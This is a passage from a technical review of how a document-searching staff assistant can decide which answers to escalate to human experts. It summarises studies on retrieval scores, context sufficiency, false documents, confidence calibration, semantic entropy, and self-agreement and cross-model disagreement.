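| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |

Using the top score to escalate 90% of questions would improve accuracy on the rest by 2.3 percentage points. Using the gap would improve it by 10.6 points, but 26% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the expected loss on those remaining answers averages about $26 each, so expert review would be worthwhile for them too.

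Part of the gap's lead over the top score comes from one retriever, Qwen2, for which questions with high top scores were answered less accurately than average. With Qwen2, 39.1% of answers were right in the tenth of questions with the highest top scores, compared with 65.8% across all questions and 76.8% in the tenth with the largest gaps. Without Qwen2, the gap's average lead at a 10% answer rate falls from 8.3 points to 6. The top score did better than the gap at that rate for two retrievers, BM25 and RaDeR, though each retriever's result at that rate rests on only about 138 answers.

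The top score predicted a right answer with an average AUROC of 0.513, and the gap did so with 0.573. Both are well below the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found typical for scores computed from the model's answers, though on easier factual questions. The gap was also worse at predicting a right answer than a successful search, where its AUROC was 0.622. Some loss is expected, because a model can answer from memory after a failed search and can misread a good document after a successful one. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) treats the usefulness of the documents and the quality of the answer as separate things to predict.

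### A nuclear regulator's decrees

Much better numbers come from the Czech State Office for Nuclear Safety, which can't send its documents to outside AI services and wanted a check that would run on its own machines. Veselý's thesis and *Your Retriever Already Knows* (Veselý, Průšek and Franc, 2026), a paper based on the same work, used 517 pages from five of the office's decrees. GPT-4o wrote 1,510 questions: 510 direct questions, each answerable from a single page, 500 paraphrases of those, and 500 questions on topics the decrees don't cover. A search succeeded if the one right page was in the top ten results.

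The predictor uses 24 numbers per question. Fifteen describe the shape of the scores, four describe the similarity across the whole collection, and five describe surface features of the question, such as its length and whether it contains digits. A simple regression model combines them. It was trained on 1,208 labelled questions and tested on the other 302. A second version added a language model's rating of whether the retrieved pages were sufficient, using Qwen3.5-35B. This hybrid reached the AUROC of 0.931.

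The thesis also gives results by type of question, and these happen to match the two failures that retrieval scores might detect.

| Predictor | All questions | Did the search fetch the page? (answerable questions only) | Does the collection cover the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.545 | 0.665 | 0.489 |
| 24 features | 0.905 | 0.734 | 0.949 |
| Language model reading the pages | 0.876 | 0.742 | 0.886 |
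| Features and language model | 0.931 | 0.759 | 0.970 |

So the high score of 0.931 comes mostly from recognising questions on topics the decrees didn't cover. These questions made up 100 of the 128 failed searches in the test set, and therefore 78% of the comparisons behind the score. If 78% of the failures had instead been on answerable questions, the same predictor would have scored about 0.81. On answerable questions alone it scored 0.759, but that figure is based on only 28 failures.

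The Mirage benchmarks have almost the opposite mix of questions. Their questions come with relevant documents, usually several in the reasoning sets, so a failed search means the retriever missed a relevant document that was in the collection. This kind of failure is the harder one to detect for every predictor in the Czech table except the top score.

Other features of the Czech corpus also helped. It was small, each answerable question had exactly one right page, and GPT-4o wrote each direct question from the text of that page, whereas real employees often don't know the handbook's vocabulary. The absent-topic questions may have been recognisable by their style, since some cite a decree that isn't in the collection and the predictor's inputs included digits and word lengths. Veselý and colleagues say the main remaining work is a test on live questions.

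Local labels probably made the largest difference. The same 24 features were also tested on ViDoRe, a benchmark of 14,514 questions about page images in eight fields, including finance, physics and human resources. The predictor averaged 0.856 when it was trained and tested within each field, but 0.706 when it was tested on a field left out of its training. That is somewhat below the 0.748 that Holdcroft and colleagues got on semantic matching, with different questions, using the gap alone and no training. An organisation that can't label about a thousand of its own searches should expect a score closer to 0.706 or 0.748 than to 0.931.

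The fixed cut-off still worked poorly when it was set using labels. Veselý used half of the answerable questions to choose similarity cut-offs that the right page would clear for a set share of questions. When that share was 80%, the median number of pages clearing the cut-off was 8. The median rose to 27 at 90% and to 106, a fifth of the collection, at 95%.

### Documents missing from the collection

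Veselý describes the scores for an absent topic as flat and low, but the results show only the flatness. The best page had an average similarity of 0.42 on absent topics and 0.41 on answerable questions, so the top score couldn't be used to distinguish them. A retriever always returns the nearest pages it has, and in a collection about nuclear safety some page is fairly near to any question about nuclear safety. With thresholds set to accept 90% of the direct questions, the language model that read the pages accepted 28% of the absent-topic questions, compared with 12% for the features and 6% for the hybrid. Veselý attributes the language model's result to the retrieved pages looking relevant in a general way.

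Flat scores are evidence that a topic is missing, but a collection can also lack one document on a topic it otherwise covers well. Suppose the handbook has a page on parental leave for birth parents, but the adoption policy is in a folder that nobody connected to the assistant. A search for adoption leave returns the birth-parent page at 0.85 and the next page at 0.62, so the top score is high and the gap is large. The adoption policy might score 0.90 if someone uploaded it, but until then none of the scores reflect its absence.

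As with the outdated handbook, a better formula can't help, because the search works from the same question and documents whether or not the adoption policy exists in another folder. A predictor can learn that certain score patterns often accompany missing material, as the Czech one did, but it can't detect a gap when the scores look like those of a successful search.

A missed document is easier to deal with, because the assistant can search again. Some retrievers are sensitive to wording. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* reports that replacing words with synonyms lowered ReasonIR's ranking quality from 24.1 to 18.7 but slightly raised GTE-Qwen2's. If a reworded question or a second retriever finds a clearly better page, the first search missed it. If several attempts find nothing better, the document is more likely to be absent, though a high-scoring related page, like the birth-parent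 page, would stop most systems from searching again. To find documents missing from the collection, someone has to compare it with an outside list, such as the HR department's register of current policies, or record each time an expert answers an escalated question from a document the assistant never had.

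## If the documents contain an answer, is the model's answer right?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term in a way that a person or a model can apply when reading the retrieved pages. A question *Q* and documents *C* have sufficient context if some *A′* is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. "Plausible" means that *A′* is the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks for someone's birthplace.

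The definition deliberately leaves out the true answer, because nobody has it when the question comes in. As a result, a document with a false answer still counts as sufficient. For example, the outdated handbook's page on carrying over leave makes "five days" a plausible answer, so the context is sufficient even though the limit is now ten.

The definition is otherwise strict. A reader may combine facts from several pages but may not guess at a missing link between them. If the documents point to more than one answer, they must contain enough information to choose between them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further line about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

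### A model that rates the documents

To test whether a model could apply this definition, Joren and colleagues chose 115 difficult pairs of questions and documents and labelled them by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. Its precision and recall imply that 62 pairs were sufficient and 53 were not, and that it mislabelled four in each group. It therefore labelled about 8% of the insufficient pairs as sufficient, though with only 53 of them the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%.

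They then used this rater to sort questions from three public datasets and tested four models on them (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B). The models did better with sufficient context, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. With insufficient context, they were still right 35% to 62% of the time. Having documents also made them more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without and 19% with. Some of that change is expected, because retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions, but both models also gave wrong answers when the documents were insufficient.

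Escalating every question with insufficient context would therefore send many right answers to the experts, and would miss the errors made with sufficient context. Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's verdict with the model's own estimate that its answer was right, using a logistic regression trained to predict errors. If *c* is the model's confidence and *s* is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, the predicted probability of error *p* has the form

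$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 - b_1 c - b_2 s.$$

Suppose the fitted weights are 2, 4 and 1.5, and the threshold for expert review is a 5% chance of error. An answer with 95% confidence and sufficient context has a 3.6% chance of being wrong, so it goes straight to the employee. An answer with the same confidence but insufficient context has a 14% chance of being wrong, so an expert reads it first. An answer with sufficient context but only 80% confidence has a 6.3% chance of being wrong, so it also goes to the expert.

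Compared with confidence alone, the combined rule raised accuracy on accepted answers by 2% to 10%. The largest gains came with Gemma on HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from two Wikipedia pages. On Musique, a harder set where Gemma got only 18% right, the regression gave the sufficiency verdict zero weight, so the combined rule was the same as using confidence alone.

### When the model misreads the documents

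The models in that study date from 2024, but later ones still make mistakes when the documents contain the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on 54 questions about invented companies, products and people, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Each question came with at least eight passages, including those needed to answer it. GPT-5 got about 85% right in Japanese and 83% in English. The best scores were o4-mini's 90% in Japanese and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 87% in English.

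One question asked about the prices of three companies' meeting rooms. Only one company's price list had extra notes that changed the fee, and the model gave the basic fee anyway. Other errors were less serious, such as answering "500 MB" when the question asked for gigabytes. There are so few questions that each one changes a model's score by nearly two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Newer models may well misread documents less often.

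A sufficiency rater can't catch a misreading, because it never sees the model's answer. *SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a check that does. A small model reads each passage together with the question and the proposed answer, and estimates whether the passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither. A classifier combines these estimates into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or insufficient. The system also computes

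$$\text{score} = \Pr(\text{supported}) - \beta u,$$

where *u* grows when the passages disagree or leave something uncovered, and β sets how much that matters. The system answers only if the verdict is "supported" and the score clears a threshold. If *u* is 0.4 and β is 0.5, for example, a 90% probability of support becomes a score of 0.7. This check could catch an assistant that reads "five days" and answers "fifteen", but it would still pass "five days" from the outdated handbook.

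### When the documents cover part of the question

Employees often ask several things at once. Someone adopting a child might ask how long the leave is, whether it is paid and how much notice to give. If the documents cover only the length and the pay, the definition of sufficient context classes them as insufficient for the whole question, even though the assistant could safely answer two of the three parts.

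Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, used five three-part questions on subjects such as immigration and university admissions, and scored each part separately. Each question came with six sets of reference material, making 30 cases, and some sets left out the information for one or two parts. Two models answered every case five times. One version of the prompt only supplied the material. The other also included instructions to answer only from the material and to point out any part it didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, including its own.

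| | Haiku 4.5, no instruction | Haiku 4.5, with instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts where the model made a claim anyway | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

One extra sentence in the prompt almost entirely stopped the models from filling gaps, with little downside for Haiku and a modest one for Llama. Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. For example, "many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "no", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5".

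These errors are harder to count than they appear from the table. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 and with the Sonnet judge on 22. Most disagreements were about whether an answer had gone slightly beyond its source. An escalation rule that relies on a model to check answers against documents would have the same trouble with these cases.

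One person wrote all the cases, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other questions. Still, the gap-filling result suggests a simple improvement for the staff assistant. It could split a question into parts, rate whether the documents are sufficient for each one, and ask the expert only about the notice period. Mohammadi also describes the Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (Zhang and Wu, 2026), which uses five levels instead of just sufficient or insufficient. One level is for partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. Zhang and Wu found that models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted.

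### When the document is wrong

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compares missing documents with false ones on the same questions. Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, answered questions from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. To create a false document, software replaced the answer in a passage with a different answer of the same type. For a question asking who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", it changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The software could make a clean swap for 532 of the 1,000 questions. The model received the altered passage with four others that didn't contain the answer. In the missing-document version, none of the five passages contained it.

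The table shows how often the models answered under five different policies, averaged over the three models and two question sets.

| Policy | Answered, documents missing | Answered, document false | Answered, documents true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain if the context is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
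| Abstain if the answer conflicts with one from memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if any passage contradicts the answer from memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

With the plain instruction to abstain, the models almost never answered when the documents were missing, but they answered 41.6% of the questions when a document contained a planted falsehood. Of those answers, 63% repeated the falsehood and 3% were correct. Asking the models to first consider whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question changed little, which makes sense because the false passage is sufficient.

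In the other 58% of cases, the models did not necessarily notice the falsehood. HotpotQA questions depend on two passages, and the false-document version included only one, so a model could reasonably decline because the other was missing. The models answered 20% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 63% of those from Natural Questions, where one passage is enough. Setiawan attributes the difference to swapped names clashing with the other facts in a longer chain of reasoning. Both effects probably contribute, but the 63% is the better guide to a simple question about the handbook.

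The two policies that use the model's memory reduced these answers, but they also removed many correct ones. Comparing the two answers made the models decline half of the questions they had answered correctly from true documents. The likely reason is that their memories were poor, since they got only 12% of the 532 questions right without documents. In a test with Llama on Natural Questions, Setiawan replaced the answer from memory with the true answer and checked the passages against that. The share of good answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the models answered about as few questions with false documents as before (6.9% compared with 7.4%).

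Comparing the documents with a second source can work if that source is reliable. A larger model may have learned more about singers, but it can't have learned that a company changed its leave policy last month. For the staff assistant, the second source would have to be something like the payroll system's record of the carry-over limit.

### When the model knew the answer anyway

Joren and colleagues examined why models so often answered correctly with insufficient context. Some questions had a yes-or-no answer or only a few possible answers, so a guess could be right. Other questions needed two facts, and the documents supplied one while the model had learned the other in training. Sometimes the rater had wrongly judged the documents insufficient. They think the most common reason was that the model had already learned the whole answer in training.

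How often that happens depends on the subject. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions from several fields. On one set of programming questions, the model got 88% right without documents and 86% with ordinary retrieval. A rule that escalated these questions whenever the search failed would mostly send correct answers to the experts. On a set of questions about a particular software project, the model got 21% right without documents and 76% with them. The staff assistant gets both kinds of question. A model may know the legal minimum for annual leave, but it can't know the company's own rules without the documents.

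The importance of these unnecessary reviews depends on what a review costs. Suppose 300 questions have insufficient context and the model gets 62% of them right, the top of Joren and colleagues' range. At $5 each, reviewing all 300 costs $1,500 and prevents 114 errors that would cost $11,400, so it is worthwhile even though experts also read 186 correct answers. If a review instead cost $64, roughly the ratio in the content moderation system, reviewing them all would cost $19,200, more than the errors would. The organisation would then need the model's confidence, or some other score, to choose which answers to check.

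Models can also cause unnecessary escalation by declining to answer when the documents are sufficient. In the test by Itai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was best at declining when it should, but it declined 26% of the questions it could have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. Training can reduce this problem, though *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that better refusal behaviour did not necessarily bring better calibration or accuracy.

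### How documents change the model's confidence

The combined rule relies on the model's confidence to catch what the sufficiency rater misses, but the documents affect that confidence too. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when a model receives documents. The axioms assume that the documents are true and don't contradict each other. In the main example, the model has to name Manchester United's stadium, which is Old Trafford.

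| Axiom | Answer without documents | Answer with documents | Answer the documents support | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | fall |
| Negatively consistent | Wembley | Wembley | Old Trafford | rise |
| Positively changed | Wembley | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | fall |
| Negatively changed | Old Trafford | Wembley | Old Trafford | rise |
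| Neutrally consistent | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | none, they are unrelated | stay about the same |

Soudani and colleagues tested seven scoring methods with two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The methods generally satisfied the two axioms that require uncertainty to fall, but largely broke the two that require it to rise, because uncertainty usually fell in those cases too. For example, they gave Llama 2 relevant documents for questions about well-known and obscure people and things. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one with the documents, its average semantic entropy fell from 4.83 to 3.69. When it kept a wrong answer, the average fell from 4.39 to 4.11, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

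The methods also often failed the axiom about unrelated documents. For Llama 2, only two of the seven methods partly satisfied it. Across all questions in the same set, unrelated documents lowered the average semantic entropy from 4.86 to 4.37, but on questions where the answer stayed the same, the average rose from 3.90 to 4.32.

A score that breaks an axiom can still be useful for escalation. The axioms compare the same question with and without documents, while an escalation rule compares different answers that all have documents. In the test with relevant documents, wrong answers still had higher average entropies (3.69 to 4.11) than right ones (3.05 to 3.11). But all the averages were lower than they had been without documents, so an organisation that keeps its old threshold after adding retrieval will probably escalate too few answers.

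Soudani and colleagues also proposed a correction. A fact-checking model estimates how well the documents support the answer given without them ($R_1$) and the answer given with them ($R_2$), and another model estimates whether the two answers mean the same thing ($E$). All three estimates run from 0 to 1. The corrected uncertainty is

$$U' = (1.20 - 0.05E - 0.05R_1 - 0.90R_2)\,U.$$

The multiplier is 0.30 if the documents support the new answer and the old answer was different and unsupported, and 1.20 if the two answers differ and the documents support neither. Applying it to Llama 2's semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 on the questions about people and things, and from 0.73 to 0.80 on trivia. Nearly all the adjustment comes from $R_2$, so the correction relies on the documents being true. With the outdated handbook, it could cut the uncertainty of "five days" by 70%, making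 a confident error more likely.

Documents in real search results can also disagree. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models with 8 billion parameters a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two extra passages. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, the calibration error of the models' stated confidence rose by 32% for one and 35% for the other. Their average confidence hardly changed despite the contradiction. When the extra passages were irrelevant, the models' stated confidence rose on average and became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

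Some measures of confidence react differently. Nguyen and colleagues measured uncertainty by counting the multiple-choice options a model couldn't rule out. When they added ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones, most methods became less accurate on two of three question sets, but also less certain, as they should. A model's wording seems to be a poorer guide. *BLUFF-1000*, a test of seven models, found that they often didn't adjust how certain they sounded as the evidence got worse.

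The order of the documents can also matter. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six open models answered biomedical questions with one correct and one contradictory document, and reversing the documents' order changed both their answers and their confidence. A score that accounted for the conflict was better than confidence alone at finding safe answers in the hardest cases. But automated systems have trouble recognising such conflicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in a recent fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

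Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend that a model fall back on its own knowledge when passages contradict each other. That may work for public facts, but it won't help with a company's leave policy. If two editions of the handbook give different limits and neither shows which is current, the assistant should send the question and both pages to an expert.

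## How is disagreement turned into an uncertainty score?

Before large language models, researchers measured disagreement by training the same kind of network several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training separate networks (five by default) on the same data, each from a different random start and with the examples in a different order. Training on the same data leads the networks to similar predictions where there are many examples, but their predictions spread out where there are too few to constrain them.

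When the networks predict a number, network *m* gives a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. If $\bar\mu$ is the average of the *M* means, the variance of the whole ensemble is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the networks' own average uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. If five networks each have a variance of 1 and all predict 10, the total is 1. If they predict 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, the disagreement adds 8 and the total is 9.

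Few organisations can afford to train a second large language model just to compare it with the first, so builders instead sample several answers from one model or put the same question to models from other companies. Repeated samples can estimate only the first term, because they all come from one set of weights. Comparing different companies' models can estimate something like the second term, although the models learned from overlapping data and may share mistakes.

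### Semantic entropy

To measure self-agreement, the software has to decide which answers count as the same. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, does this by meaning. The software first asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A smaller model then puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. Finally, the software computes the entropy over the groups, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*:

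$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

Suppose the staff assistant answers the same question about annual leave ten times, giving "25 days" four times, "five weeks" three times, "20 days" twice and "30 days" once. Grouped by wording, the answers have an entropy of 1.28. Grouped by meaning, "25 days" and "five weeks" count as the same answer, so the shares become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one.

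Self-agreement in this example is 0.7 regardless of how the other three answers are split. The entropy would be 0.61 if all three said "20 days" and 0.94 if all three were different.

Some versions weight the groups by the model's probabilities instead of counting answers. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), the two versions differed by at most 0.005 in AUROC on five question sets, and the probability version scored between 0.72 and 0.84. The grouping method matters much more. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports that a different test for whether two answers match raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.73 over 18 combinations of model and dataset.

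For short answers, a score based on word overlap may be enough. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two models with 3 billion parameters on trivia and found no clear difference between this score and semantic entropy. But the models got only 12 and 5 of 200 questions right, so the test could have missed a fairly large difference.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are arbitrary and so tend to change from sample to sample. If the model repeats an error in every sample, the entropy is 0. No right answer can score lower, so the AUROC for such errors can't be above 0.5. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a 2025 test by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for errors repeated in all fifteen samples.

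### How often self-agreement is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest check of self-agreement. It analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from three models in the GPT-4.1 family for a university course. The students asked each assigned question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

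Ding compared self-agreement with whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation (0 means no relationship, 1 means the two rankings match exactly) ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. It was lowest for the largest model, gpt-4.1, on GPQA.

| GPQA results | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
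| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

High agreement was almost useless for filtering out gpt-4.1's errors. Accepting only its high-agreement answers would have reduced the error rate from 52% to 48%. Gpt-4.1-mini's answers agreed with each other less often, but their agreement was a better sign that the answer was right.

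Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of them, and gpt-4.1 on 56%. Some GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would inflate the error rates. Neither problem should affect the staff assistant much, because employees don't usually give it four options to choose from.

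GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its 48% is a poor estimate for current models. Ding also ran a smaller test on three newer Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7 had at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it had that level of agreement, and its rank correlation was 0.74, higher than for any GPT-4.1 model. As in the GPT-4.1 family, the model with the highest agreement wasn't the most accurate.

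Many newer models also reason at length before they answer. Althoubi tested the effect of this on two Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. Each model answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. If *n* answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the chance that two of them match is

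$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if four of six wrong answers match and the other two each differ from all the rest, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match is 12 in 30, or 0.4. With reasoning switched on, the average chance rose in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on one set of maths problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA.

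Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Switching a staff assistant to a reasoning model would therefore probably reduce its mistakes, but repeated sampling might miss more of those that remained.

Self-agreement does worst on the answers that an escalation rule would otherwise accept. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that a model gave a probability of at least 95%. On these, self-agreement had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which requires no repeated sampling, did better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

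### Why wrong samples agree

Samples may agree on a wrong answer because the model tends to produce it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement comes from this tendency. Different students had often sampled the same question, which gave several batches of 50 answers to compare.

For each batch with a wrong majority, Zhang and colleagues used the other batches to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer. They then simulated batches of independent answers with those probabilities, kept the simulated batches with a wrong majority, and calculated

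$$\varphi=\frac{\text{average agreement in simulated wrong batches}}{\text{average agreement in real wrong batches}}.$$

Suppose the model picks one wrong option 70% of the time in the other batches. Independent samples would then agree on it about 70% of the time. If agreement in the real batch is 80%, φ is 0.875, so the model's preference for that option accounts for most of the agreement.

For the GPT-4.1 models, φ was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also sampled five newer open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. For these, φ was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten tests, so answer preferences alone would produce about as much wrong agreement as the real samples showed. The values above 1 are explained by estimating preferences from a limited number of samples.

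The difference between the two groups may come from how the answers were collected rather than from the models. Ding's students wrote their own prompts, so the model's preferences could vary from batch to batch, while the open models all answered under one fixed procedure. Zhang and colleagues found that variation between batches could account for the unexplained agreement on AIME.

If a model tends to give the same wrong answer, drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how often it does so. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this on trivia questions with five models. Going from 5 samples to 20 raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the model. One sample from each of the five models did better than 20 from any single one, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93.

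### Comparing a model with its peers

Hamidieh and colleagues split disagreement into a within-model part and a cross-model part, much as the ensemble formula does. Let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be the answers of the model being checked, and $r^{(i)}_1,\dots,r^{(i)}_n$ the answers of comparison model *i*, out of *m*. The similarity *s* of two answers is 1 if they mean the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Then

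$$\text{within-model variation}=1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{j}s(r_k,r_j),$$

$$\text{total uncertainty}=1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{j}s\bigl(r_k,r^{(i)}_j\bigr),$$

$$\text{cross-model term}=\text{total uncertainty}-\text{within-model variation}.$$

Suppose the assistant's model says "five days" every time. Two of four other models always agree, and the other two always give answers that have a similarity of 0 to it. The within-model variation is 0, the total is 1 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the cross-model term is 0.5. A check based only on self-agreement would have passed this answer. If all four other models also say "five days", perhaps because they all use the same outdated handbook, every term is 0.

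The cross-model term can also be negative. If the assistant's model outputs "25 days" in seven samples out of ten and "20 days" in the other three, its within-model variation is 0.42. If the other models all give "25 days", the total is 0.30 and the cross-model term is −0.12. An escalation rule should therefore normally use the total, which measures how much the model's answers differ from the other models' answers.

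The main experiments used five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on the first 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. To keep the comparison fair, Hamidieh and colleagues calculated the total from two answers per model and the within-model variation from ten answers by one model. The table gives the average AUROC over the five models for six of the tasks.

| Task | Within-model variation | Cross-model term | Total |
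|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The total had the higher average on all ten tasks. Two of the largest gains, on CoQA and translation, are uncertain because each model made only three to nine mistakes on each task. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because the models got 29% to 42% of those questions wrong. The cross-model term was also clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones among the 5% of answers with the least within-model variation, where it was most needed.

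The improvement was much smaller when Hamidieh and colleagues used the scores to withhold answers. When they withheld the most uncertain 20%, accuracy on the rest averaged 64.9% over the ten tasks using the total and 64.1% using within-model variation. Using the total raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA but lowered it from 75% to 73% on TruthfulQA. An organisation that escalates a fifth of its cases might therefore notice little benefit from the extra models.

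Comparing models works best when they give the same right answer and different wrong ones. It helped little on TruthfulQA, where many different answers can be right. It can also penalise a model that is more accurate than the others. Llama 3.1 was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, yet its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63 when the score included the other models' answers.

Larger commercial models showed a similar pattern. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that across seven benchmarks, agreement between models was also better than a model's agreement with itself for choosing among candidate answers.

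The extra models don't have to generate more text, but the computer has to load them. On a single graphics processor, the trivia test took 392 seconds with five models and 244 with one. With five processors running in parallel, it took about 78 seconds.

### A second model that only reads the answer

A second model can also check an answer without writing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give it the question together with the first model's answer. In a single pass, it computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. If the answer has *T* tokens and the second model gives token *t* the probability $p_t$, the score is

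$$\text{cross-model perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Bigr).$$

The score is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the second model assigns to the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is 1.16. If the last token is instead a wrong number with a probability of only 0.02, the score is 4.11. In an example from the paper, Llama-3-8B incorrectly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability.

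The same pass also produces a cross-model entropy, which measures how unsure the second model is about each token, regardless of which token the first model chose. Gorbett and Jana compared both scores with methods that need more compute, on pairs where the second model was at least five percentage points more accurate than the first. The table shows the average AUROCs.

| Method | General knowledge (multiple choice) | Trivia with documents | Trivia without documents | School maths |
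|---|---|---|---|---|
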